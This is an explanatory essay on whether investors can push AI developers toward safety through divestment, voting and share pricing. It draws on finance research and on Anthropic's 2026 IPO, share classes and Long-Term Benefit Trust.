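# Whether investors can discipline AI developers on safety, and how markets price AI risk

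## What investors own and how share prices form

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some, like Anthropic and OpenAI, are standalone companies, while others belong to larger firms, as Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. They all need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and much of that money comes from investors, which may let investors influence how carefully a developer behaves. Investors could refuse to own its shares, use their rights as owners to press for changes, or pay less for the shares when the company takes risks. Whether any of this works depends on what a share entitles its holder to and what moves its price.

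### A claim on future payouts

A share is part ownership of a company. It gives its holder a claim on the company's future payouts to its owners, mostly dividends and share buybacks, and usually a vote at the annual meeting. Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, even if the company collapses owing billions.

Investors value a dollar next year below a dollar today, and a doubtful dollar below a certain one. So they discount future payouts at a yearly rate, k, which is the return they require before they will fund the company. From the company's side, k is its cost of capital. If next year's payout per share is D, and payouts then grow at a steady rate g forever, the discounted payouts add up to a price of

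P = D / (k − g)

For example, if the payout is $1, the required return (k) is 9% and growth (g) is 5%, the price is $1/(0.09 − 0.05), or $25. The formula only works when k is larger than g, and no real company grows at a constant rate, so analysts usually forecast each of the early years separately and use the formula for the years after that.

The formula is crude, but it shows how much of a share's value lies far in the future. In the example, the first ten payouts account for only about 31% of the $25 price. If the growth rate is half a point lower, the price drops 11% to $22.22, even though next year's payout is unchanged. Anthropic is a more extreme case, because anyone who buys its shares is paying for profits it has yet to make. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company took in $16.2 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and lost $104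 billion in the first nine months, much of it through a one-off charge.

A company gets money from its shares only when it sells new ones. Anthropic did so in November 2026 in its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*, the offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.34 billion before fees. Shares sold by Anthropic accounted for $79.38 billion of this, and existing holders sold the rest. By early December the share price was 45% above the offer price, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That rise brought Anthropic no cash. Managers still have reasons to care about the price, because a higher price lets the company raise more when it next sells new shares, and because many managers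 own shares themselves.

### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision that causes it, such as factory smoke that drifts over neighbours. The formula has no term for harm to people outside the company, so such harm moves the share price only by changing D, g or k. It often does, because victims sue, customers leave, or regulators fine the company or restrict what it may sell. Investors may also start to demand a higher return for holding the shares. If none of this happens, the harm does not affect the share price, however large it is.

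Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering releasing a model early. Doing so would add $1 billion to the value of its future profits, but it carries a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage to other people, an expected harm of $3 billion. If the company would have to pay for all of that damage, the early release lowers its value by $2 billion, and its shareholders should want a delay. If courts would make it pay only a tenth, the expected bill is $300 million and the release raises its value by $700 million, although the expected harm to outsiders is the same. Share prices can also leave out benefits to other people. If a model helps to cure a disease and its developer earns only the subscription fee, the share price reflects only the fee.

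Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, is an example of the gap. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little in it about the risks to people other than investors. This is a little unfair, because a prospectus is meant to inform buyers about their own risks. Anthropic did warn that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", as quoted in an L.A. Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But it listed this warning among the risk factors, which are reasons why a buyer of the shares might lose money.

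Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the duty extends to "those materially affected by our conduct". This duty binds the company but not the traders who set its share price.

### Lower payouts and higher risk premiums

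Suppose the $25 share falls to $20. Investors may expect lower payouts. For example, if they think a run of lawsuits will probably take a fifth of every payout, D drops to 80 cents and the price is 0.80/0.04, or $20. Or they may expect the same payouts as before but be warier of holding the share, so they require a return of 10% a year instead of 9%. The price is then 1/0.05, which is also $20.

An investor who buys at $20 after the lawsuits still expects to earn 9% a year, while one who buys at $20 after the change of mood expects 10%. The additional percentage point comes from a larger risk premium, which is the extra expected return investors demand for holding a risk they cannot remove by diversifying. An outsider could not tell from the price alone which of the two had happened.

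Spreading money across many shares reduces risk. If 100 shares have unrelated yearly returns, each with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely results scatter) of 40%, an investor who divides money equally among them faces a standard deviation of 40%/√100, or 4%. The risk of fraud, a botched product or a lawsuit at one company is mostly diversifiable in this way. Investors can shed it at little cost, so they have little reason to demand extra return for bearing it. Recessions and wars hit most companies at once, so they create undiversifiable risk, which remains however many shares an investor owns.

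In the capital asset pricing model, the standard textbook model, the required return k equals the return on a safe asset plus β times the premium on the whole market, where β (beta) measures how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. With an invented safe return of 4% and an invented market premium of 5 percentage points, a β of 1 gives the 9% used above, and a β of 1.2 gives 10%.

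The risk of an accident that would ruin one AI developer but leave the rest of the economy unharmed lowers that developer's share price by reducing its expected payouts, but adds little or nothing to its risk premium. Investors who also own its rivals may even recover part of the loss as customers switch to those companies. Diversified investors have reason to demand a higher return only if an accident could drag down most of the market.

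### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked what people do when a firm or organisation gets worse. Customers can switch brands and members can resign, which he called exit, or they can stay and complain, which he called voice. He thought that a credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but that where leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and managers no longer hear their complaints.

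For a shareholder, exit means selling a company's shares, or refusing to buy them, because of its conduct. Voice means using an owner's rights to change that conduct, by voting, filing proposals for the annual meeting or pressing managers in private. When a shareholder sells, the shares go to a buyer who may well mind the company's conduct less, and the company loses no cash, whereas it loses revenue when a customer leaves. Selling therefore puts pressure on a company only if enough investors stay away to push the share price down, which means a higher k in the formula. Voice can influence the company's decisions directly, without any change in the price, if shareholders have enough votes or managers are willing to listen.

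### How information gets into prices

A lawsuit risk or a careless release can lower a share price only after someone who trades finds out about it. The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices fully reflect all available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* traces this definition to a 1970 paper by Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, and explains that competition among traders moves information into prices. Traders who see a sign that a share is worth more than its price buy it, which raises the price until the sign no longer offers a profit. When the news is bad, they sell, and the price falls in the same way.

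"Efficient" here means that the price reflects information about the value of the shares. Even a perfectly efficient price can leave out every cost the company imposes on others, because those costs don't reduce what shareholders will receive.

In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the extreme version of the efficient market hypothesis "surely false" because it would require information and trading to cost nothing. He preferred a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. Prices can meet this weaker standard even if investors know little about a developer's safety. For example, if a fund would have to spend $5 million to find out how well a developer tests its models but could make only $2 million by trading on the answer (both figures are invented), it will not investigate.

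A deeper difficulty is that testing whether a price is right requires a model of the right price. When the two disagree, either the market or the model may be wrong. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. In its first weeks of trading, Anthropic's stock fell below $83 and then climbed to 45% above that price. We can't tell from the price record whether investors revised their forecasts of its profits, changed the return they require from a risky AI company in a nervous market, or were simply wrong at the low or the high.

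Random daily price changes also don't prove that the price level is sensible. Fama discusses models by Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers in which prices move far from true value and return over years, while daily changes look random. He and Kenneth French found the long reversals these models predict when they studied American share returns from 1926 to 1985, but the strong evidence disappeared when they excluded the years before 1941. It is equally hard to prove or rule out large, slow pricing errors across a whole market.

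### Event studies

Much of the evidence on how investors react to harms and promises comes from event studies, which test whether a share price moved unusually when a piece of news came out. Fama thought such studies give the most direct evidence on market efficiency, because they depend least on the choice of pricing model. The choice hardly matters over a single day, because a required return of 9% a year is less than 0.04% per trading day.

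The first step is to fix the date. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, insist on the day when the market first learns the news, and on a window around it that is as short as possible. The researcher then takes an earlier stretch of trading, typically 120 to 250 days according to the teaching notes *Session 01 foundations*, and estimates from it how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is whatever remains:

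AR = R − (α + βR_market)

R is the share's return on the day and R_market is the market's. β is again the share's sensitivity to the market, and α (alpha) is the share's usual return on a day when the market does not move. Suppose α is 0.1% and β is 1.5, and on the day of an AI accident the market falls 2% while the developer's share falls 5%. The normal return would have been 0.1% + 1.5 × (−2%), or −2.9%, so the abnormal return is −2.1%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is an abnormal loss of $21 billion.

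A move of this size may not be a response to the accident, because share prices move for many reasons. If this share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, which is again an invented figure, it will move by 2.1% or more in either direction on roughly three days in ten. A researcher using the usual 5% standard of significance would need a move of about 4%, or $40 billion, before ruling out chance. The error formula in *Session 02 normal return models* implies that once the earlier stretch of trading is reasonably long, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the share's own daily noise, so a longer history barely helps. Averaging over 50 unrelated events does help, reducing the noise in this example from 2% to about 0.3%. It helps less for AI developers, because there are few of them and their news tends to arrive on the same days.

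The online text *Event Studies* explains that abnormal returns are descriptive, and that treating one as the effect of an event requires further assumptions, such as that no other news came out that day. A result near zero may mean that investors did not care, that they had already expected the news, or that they expected a fine and a gain in market share to cancel out. Since the method measures changes in the value of shares, it does not estimate harm to anyone other than shareholders.

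The newest listings have hardly any trading history. Anthropic will not have 120 trading days until about May 2027. On its first day it closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price and nearly 13% below the first trade, while the main American indexes sank to seven-month lows. Without an estimated β, researchers cannot work out what a normal return would have been. They sometimes get round this by assuming that every share moves one for one with the market. The resulting errors cancel out across a large sample of firms, but not in a study of one firm.

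### Which AI developers investors can buy

In December 2026 the leading American developers differ a good deal in how directly an outsider can own them.

| AI developer | How an outside investor can own it | What else the investor gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet shares | Search, advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Meta shares | Facebook, Instagram and their advertising |
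| xAI | SpaceX shares, on the market since June 2026 | Rockets, satellite internet, the social network X |
| Anthropic | Its own shares, on the market since 19 November 2026 | No other large business |
| OpenAI | Private funding rounds, or shares in its backers | With a backer, all of that backer's other holdings |

SpaceX took over xAI with effect from 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It went public four months later and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors cannot buy shares in xAI without also buying into SpaceX's rocket business. Alphabet and Meta also combine AI with other businesses, which weakens any signal about AI in their share prices. If an AI laboratory made up a tenth of its parent's value, news that destroyed a tenth of the laboratory's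 value would move the parent's shares by 1%, which is well within normal daily variation.

Anthropic is much closer to a pure bet on AI. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors, so they could buy in from the start. Control, however, stays with its founders and a trust.

OpenAI has no public share price. It filed confidentially for a listing in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), but by 1 December it had moved the date to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Meanwhile, it was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from its September target of $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors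 do lower OpenAI's valuation, but they do so in negotiations months apart, so nobody can match the changes to a particular day's news.

Shares in OpenAI's backers, including Microsoft and the Japanese group SoftBank, trade daily and offer a rough substitute for shares in OpenAI itself. SoftBank's shares fell sharply in December after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX in *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. But South Korea's AI-heavy stock market fell too, so some of SoftBank's drop may have reflected general worry about AI more than its stake in OpenAI.

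## Selling shares and refusing to fund

Selling an AI developer's shares, or refusing to buy them, puts pressure on the company only if the share price falls. When some investors refuse the shares, the others must hold more of them than they would have chosen. They want a higher expected return in exchange, which means a lower price today. Managers then have to sell more of the company to raise a given sum, and their own shares are worth less. If they mind this enough, they change whatever the investors objected to.

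Any of these steps can fail. Too few investors may refuse, or the others may buy the extra shares at almost the same price because they can sell similar investments to make room. A company with plenty of cash can go years without issuing shares, and one that needs money can borrow it. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, add that the buyers are less likely than the sellers to use their votes to improve a company's conduct.

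### How much refusal it takes

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models a market in which "green" investors refuse to hold polluting companies. That leaves fewer investors to share the risk of owning polluters, so the polluters' share prices fall and their cost of capital rises. A polluter cleans up only if escaping this penalty is worth more than the cost of cleaning up. Using numbers they considered realistic, Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner found that green investors had to control more than 20% of all funds before any polluter would reform. They put the actual share at 10% or less.

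A simplified version of the calculation shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose an investor puts a fraction x of their wealth into a share whose returns are unrelated to everything else they own. They want an extra return of about γxσ² for the risk, where γ is their risk aversion and σ² is the share's variance, the square of its standard deviation. If everyone is willing to hold the share, x equals w, the share's weight in the whole market. If investors with a fraction f of all wealth refuse it, the others must hold w/(1 − f) each. The required return therefore rises by

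Δk = γ · w · σ² · f/(1 − f)

In an invented case, γ is 3, w is 2%, σ is 30%, and investors with a fifth of all wealth refuse to hold the share. The willing investors go from holding 2% of their wealth in the share to holding 2.5%, and the extra return they want rises from 0.54 to 0.675 percentage points. This raises the company's cost of capital by 0.135 points. That would lower the price of the $25 share in the earlier example, which had a required return of 9% and growth of 5%, by 3.3% to $24.18. For a company that makes up only 0.1% of the market, the same refusal adds less than 0.01 points to the cost of capital and lowers the price by four cents.

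Even 0.135 points is probably too high, because it treats all of the share's ups and downs as its own. Real shares move partly together, so a willing investor can make room for more of one by selling others like it. Berk and van Binsbergen build this into their model. They divide the market into clean and dirty shares and let some investors refuse the dirty ones. In their 2023 slides of the same title, they approximate the gap this opens between the two groups' costs of capital as

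Δk ≈ market risk premium × d × f/(1 − f) × (1 − ρ²)

Here d is the dirty shares' fraction of total market value and ρ is the correlation between clean and dirty returns. For their main estimate, they counted as dirty every company in a broad US index that the index provider FTSE left out of its social-responsibility index. Such companies made up 27% of the market by value, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the clean companies. About 2% of mutual fund money was in funds that invest on environmental and social criteria. With a market premium of 6%, the formula gives

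6% × 27% × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

or 0.44 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. The last term does much of the work. Because the two groups of shares move so closely together, it removes about 86% of the effect.

The result is small under other assumptions too. A narrower definition of dirty, with a correlation of 0.8, gave 0.79 basis points. The highest estimates of the share of money that is socially minded, around 33%, come from the industry's own trade groups and gave 10.6 basis points. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk quoted 8 basis points for the trade group's estimate and thought this was still too little to affect what companies invest in. He is probably right, since managers cannot forecast the return on a new project to within a tenth of a percentage point.

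According to Knowledge at Wharton, investors who refuse to fund a company would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to move its cost of capital by over one percentage point. The 20% threshold of Heinkel and colleagues is compatible with this because it is the share needed to make companies reform, and a company that can reform cheaply may do so to escape a penalty much smaller than a full point.

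Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against share prices, using companies that joined or left FTSE's social index between 2002 and 2021. They estimated that joining raised a company's share price by 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, little money followed the index. The largest social index fund, which tracks it, held $12 billion in 2021, when the US stock market was worth $50 trillion. The test shows that refusing to hold shares has little effect when little money is involved, but not what would happen if much more were.

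### Large companies are more exposed

A company worth $1 trillion has a weight of 2% in a $50 trillion market. The leading AI developers, or the companies that own them, are about that size or larger, so by the first formula a refusal should cost them far more than it would cost an ordinary company. Investors who absorb a fifth of a trillion-dollar company take on a good deal of extra risk, while absorbing a small company's shares adds very little.

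Excluding a large company also costs the investor more. In the simple model, an investor who leaves out a stock with portfolio weight w loses the equivalent of about ½γw²σ² of their wealth each year. This cost grows with the square of the weight, while the pressure on the company grows only in proportion to it. Excluding a company with 20 times the weight therefore puts 20 times the pressure on it but costs the investor 400 times as much. At the 2% weight above, the cost is still only about $54 a year on a $1 million portfolio, which a private investor with strong views might gladly pay.

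Professional managers risk more by leaving out a share, because clients compare their returns with an index. If a share with a 2% weight rises by 45%, as Anthropic's did between its offering and early December, a fund that left it out falls 0.9 percentage points behind the index. Investors who wanted to avoid all AI developers would also have to give up Alphabet and Meta, including their profits from search and advertising.

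Index funds hold every company in an index in proportion to its weight, so they can neither refuse a company's shares nor buy extra shares that others reject. This increases the effect of other investors' refusal on the price. If index funds held a fraction p of all wealth, the last term of the first formula would become f/(1 − f − p). With p at an invented 20%, the penalty in the example rises from 0.135 to 0.18 percentage points. Funds that track an index have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index. Until then they own none, which has the same effect on the price as a refusal.

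### Tobacco, alcohol, gambling and apartheid

The main evidence that investors can lower a company's share price by avoiding it comes from "sin stocks". *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies with companies in similar industries. Institutions held about 23% of the sin companies' shares, against 28% for the others. Pension funds, universities and other institutions open to public criticism accounted for the gap, while mutual funds and hedge funds held as much as usual.

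Between 1965 and 2006, the sin stocks returned 0.26 percentage points a month more than the comparison companies, after adjusting for the usual statistical predictors of returns. A second method gave 0.29 points. Tobacco companies could have distorted these results, because they faced enormous lawsuits and fared better in them than investors had expected. Without tobacco, the extra return was 0.21 points a month, or about 2.5% a year. Sin companies were also priced 15–20% below others relative to their accounting value and similar measures.

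An extra 2.5% a year is more than 500 times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate. Hong and Kacperczyk say their results fit the model of Heinkel and colleagues, but they also point to legal risk as a reason for the higher returns. They concede that gambling companies, too, may have had unexpectedly good news during the period. Under both formulas, the industries' small size should make the penalty smaller still. Avoidance by pension funds and universities is therefore unlikely to explain all of the extra return, though it may explain some. Sin stocks in Canada and seven European markets also outperformed by about 2.5% a year, which makes pure luck less likely, but the statistical evidence there was weaker.

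Even if investors' avoidance of sin stocks fully explains the higher returns, it is unclear what the avoidance achieved. Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies relied more on debt than similar companies did, as one would expect if their managers thought the shares were too cheap to sell. The higher returns went to investors who were willing to own the shares.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied the boycott of apartheid South Africa, which they called the most important legislative and shareholder boycott up to that time. They looked at how prices responded when legislators or shareholders put pressure on companies, and when companies announced they were leaving South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, and weak evidence that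 institutions bought more of a company's shares after it pulled out.

The three authors attribute the small effect to how little business the companies did in South Africa. When a company earns a tiny part of its profits in a country, neither staying nor leaving can change the company's value much. The boycott is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a company like Anthropic, whose only large business is AI. The companies also had little to lose by giving in, whereas a developer that gave up its most advanced models would lose most of its value.

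### When expensive capital makes conduct worse

Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that if investors do manage to raise a company's cost of capital, the company may behave worse. In their study of greenhouse gas emissions, the dirtiest companies polluted more when their cost of capital rose, while the cleanest hardly changed.

Their explanation is that cleaner production usually costs money now and pays off later. A higher cost of capital makes later profits worth less today, so it favours carrying on with the dirty process. It also pushes clean companies towards quick profits, but they have little pollution to add. In the 2024 version of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue compare the insurer Travelers with Martin Marietta, which makes heavy building materials. Travelers emitted 33,477 tons of carbon in 2021 and Martin Marietta about 5.1 million. If Martin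 Marietta undid its efficiency gains since 2016, it would add about a million tons, or 30 times Travelers' total emissions.

The effect of expensive capital is hard to separate from the effect of bad business because the two usually occur together. Hartzmark and Shue used three methods and found the same pattern with each. They estimated each company's cost of capital directly and tracked its changes. They also studied companies close to financial distress, whose borrowing terms should improve most when their industry does well, and companies that pay high dividends, which can raise money more cheaply when investors are especially keen on dividends.

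AI developers face a similar trade-off. If an extra year of testing a model delayed $10 billion of profit by a year, the delay would cost about $826 million in today's money at a 9% cost of capital. A boycott that raised the cost of capital by the 0.135 percentage points of the earlier example would increase that to $837 million. The extra $11 million would rarely change the decision, so a boycott too weak to improve a developer's conduct is probably also too weak to worsen it much. Developers that are running out of money are a bigger worry, because they might release a model early to survive. Hartzmark and Shue likewise found that the dirtiest companies raised their emissions when in financial distress.

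They do not claim that avoiding polluters does harm on balance. Most of their evidence comes from ordinary changes in financing, and companies might respond differently to a boycott that its organisers promise to end if conduct improves. A boycott can also reduce pollution by shrinking polluters, even if each remaining factory is dirtier. Similarly, a developer with less money buys fewer chips. Investors who mainly want to slow AI progress might accept somewhat less careful development in exchange, but those who want each model tested more thoroughly have more reason to worry about the finding.

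### Holding the better companies

If investors shun every AI developer whatever it does, a developer gains nothing from them by becoming more careful. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, study conditional investment, in which an investor avoids most of a harmful industry but will hold a company that takes steps to reduce the harm. They compare this to executive pay, where a bonus paid regardless of results gives managers no reason to improve.

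Suppose better safety testing would cost a developer 1% of its value, and refusal by a fifth of investors lowers its price by 3.3%, as in the example. If those investors refuse whether or not the developer does the testing, skipping it saves the 1%. If they would come back once the testing was in place, the developer would gain 3.3% for the 1% it spent, and managers who own shares should want to test. At a company with a weight of 0.1%, the price would rise by less than 0.2% if the same investors came back, so the managers would still skip the tests.

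Conditional investment has two drawbacks in the model. Rewarding a company helps it expand, and a larger company may do more harm in total even if it has become more careful, whereas excluding it keeps it smaller. The promise to reward reform may also be hard to believe, because Edmans and his co-authors assume that investors cannot bind themselves to future trades. An investor who cares very strongly about the harm will stay away even after a company reforms, and managers who expect this will not reform. Reform happens only when investors care enough to penalise a harmful company but not so much that they refuse to invest in a reformed one.

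People who believe that every advanced AI system risks a catastrophe have no reason to buy even the safest developer's shares, and the developer knows this. They might still want less worried investors to hold a developer's shares only if it meets safety conditions.

More disclosure does not always help either. If investors can see exactly how much a reform costs, the share price falls to reflect it, which discourages managers who care about the price. But investors also need some way to tell real reform from publicity. Even with carbon emissions, which have a common unit, Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds mistakenly reward large percentage cuts, including trivial ones at companies that emit almost nothing. AI safety has no such unit, so investors would have to weigh a developer's test results, security and record of delaying releases, and careful investors could easily disagree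 about which developer is best.

### Demand for Anthropic's shares

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, buyers wanted more shares than it had planned to sell. According to The Tech Portal, the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each on 10 November, then raised the offering to 980 million shares at a final price of $83 on 18 November. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of these companies sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they have business reasons to invest that a safety boycott would not change.

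The first day's close of $97.17 suggests that the $83 offering price was too low. If Anthropic had sold its own part of the offering at the closing price, it would have received about $13.6 billion more. A 3.3% discount, like the one in the example, would have cost it about $2.6 billion. Any refusals on safety grounds were too few to keep the price inside the original range. Protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the first day, Stan reported. In the same week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply. He has an interest in that being true because OpenAI plans to sell shares next year, but Anthropic's offering supports his claim.

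Anthropic could probably ignore a fall in its share price for some time. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, before the offering, and only $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within 12 months. But those commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. Revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Unless revenue grows very fast, Anthropic will have to sell more shares or borrow heavily to meet its commitments. A boycott would hurt it most at that point, but could influence its decisions earlier if investors expected one.

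The price also matters to the people who run the company, because they own a lot of it. Most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering, and the seven co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% must wait up to 365 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. So the founders have a personal reason to care about the price in late 2027, while their staff can already gain or lose by it. A low price would also make hiring harder, because the company pays partly in shares and would have to hand out more of them. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so selling is one of the few things they can do if they are dissatisfied.

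Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, after as few as 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think of its safety work.

Disagreement about profits is much larger than any discount a boycott is likely to cause. Early analyst estimates ranged from a fair value of $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. An investor who sells at a 3% discount because of safety worries will easily find a buyer who believes the higher figure.

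### The first investors in Anthropic

Berk and van Binsbergen expect investors to have more influence when they put money directly into companies than when they trade existing shares. But they think direct funding matters most when it pays for something unprofitable that nobody else would fund. In their view, refusing to fund a profitable company changes little, because other investors will step in. If they are right, refusal should work best in a company's first years, when few people believe it will make money.

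People worried about AI faced this choice with Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in its first large funding round in 2021. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Critics have asked ever since why people who feared the technology would fund another company building it.

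Tallinn defends his investment by saying that the founders were prominent and would have raised the money anyway, probably from venture capitalists less interested in safety. He also intends to spend his profits from AI on AI safety. His shares are therefore a kind of insurance, because they are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work will most need the money.

Critics reply that the investors also gave Anthropic credibility. Well-known backers with a record of caring about safety assured researchers, more convincingly than venture capitalists could have, that it was a respectable place to work. Tallinn accepts that this may have helped with early hiring. Owning shares may also make it harder to criticise the company in public. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval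 of Anthropic's plans or let a financial interest bias his judgement.

Critics also object to judging each investment by itself. One refusal would have made no difference if others were willing to invest. But if worried investors, researchers and donors had all agreed not to help start another AI developer, Anthropic might have found it harder to hire and to present itself as the cautious choice. Those who agreed would also have lost the profits and their influence with the founders.

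The defence is strong as it applies to money, because several groups that left larger AI companies have raised large sums from ordinary venture capital. It is less certain than it looks today, though, since in 2021 ChatGPT did not yet exist and a new AI laboratory was a more doubtful investment. The early investors' endorsement was harder to replace, and if they sped up the race, they more likely did so through that endorsement than through their money. Whether they did more good than harm depends mostly on whether Anthropic's safety research and example have outweighed the competition it added, which is hard to judge because nobody can observe how its rivals would have behaved without it.

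The early investors who planned to give away their profits also needed to be able to sell their shares. For years those shares had no public market, so a fast advance in AI could have made the investors rich on paper while leaving them little to donate. The listing eases that problem, but those who still own more than 0.5% of the company may have to wait until November 2027 to sell.

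## Who holds the votes at AI developers

Investors who keep their shares can try to influence an AI developer by voting. Shareholders normally elect the directors, approve the auditor, give an opinion on executives' pay and vote on other shareholders' proposals. They also vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, which contains the company's basic rules. The board and the managers it appoints decide whether to train or release a model, so shareholders who dislike a decision must persuade the directors or replace them.

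At the leading American developers, ordinary shareholders cannot replace most of the directors unless insiders agree. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. At Anthropic the founders share control with a trust, and at OpenAI a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board.

### Shares with extra votes

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others, usually to keep founders in control. At Alphabet, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has none. The public can buy only A and C. If a fraction b of the voting shares have ten votes each and the rest have one, the holders of the ten-vote shares have

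10b / (1 + 9b)

of all the votes. This passes one half once b exceeds 1/11, so founders can control a company with just over 9% of its voting shares. If the company has also issued as many non-voting shares as voting ones, they need less than 5% of the whole company.

Founders can lose this kind of control gradually. Ten-vote shares usually turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them, and every new one-vote share the company issues dilutes the founders' votes. Non-voting shares, such as Alphabet's Class C, let a company raise money or pay staff without that dilution.

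SpaceX's listing in June concentrated power with Elon Musk, its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. SpaceX is also a Texas company, and since 2025 Texas law has let listed companies require investors to hold a minimum stake to submit shareholder proposals or bring some lawsuits against directors.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

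Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists five classes of shares in the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
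| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class F share's vote count adjusts so that the share always has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the other voting shares have V votes in total, the Class F share has V × 0.501/0.499. Anthropic could double the number of Class A shares without changing the founders' majority.

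Anthropic's founders own little of the company and plan to own less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the other six have similar stakes. If every share could vote, ten-vote shares would have given the founders, with 14% of the company, about 62% of the votes. But they have pledged to give 80% of their holdings to charity. If they do, their remaining 2.8% would carry only about 22% of the votes even with ten votes a share, while the Class F share would still carry 50.1%.

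Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Amodei cannot direct it alone. Any four founders usually can, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the votes of the Class A holders, who would then decide the matter. That could happen if one founder left and the other six divided evenly.

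The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which gave each of them about 1.6% of the total votes after the offering, according to Financial Express. This brings the group to roughly 61% if they all vote the same way. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote", as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported.

But the Class F share does not control most of the board, because the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide only the other three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. To bring about a dismissal, it would have to persuade the directors it has elected or replace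 them with others who would agree.

Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, The Tech Portal reported. Their Class N shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain a vote, but Class F's voting power increases to match.

### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, its shareholders kept the power to override it: a large enough majority could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the Trust's designers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the required majority would rise over time as the technology grew more powerful. The designers presented the override as a safeguard for investors in what they called an experiment.

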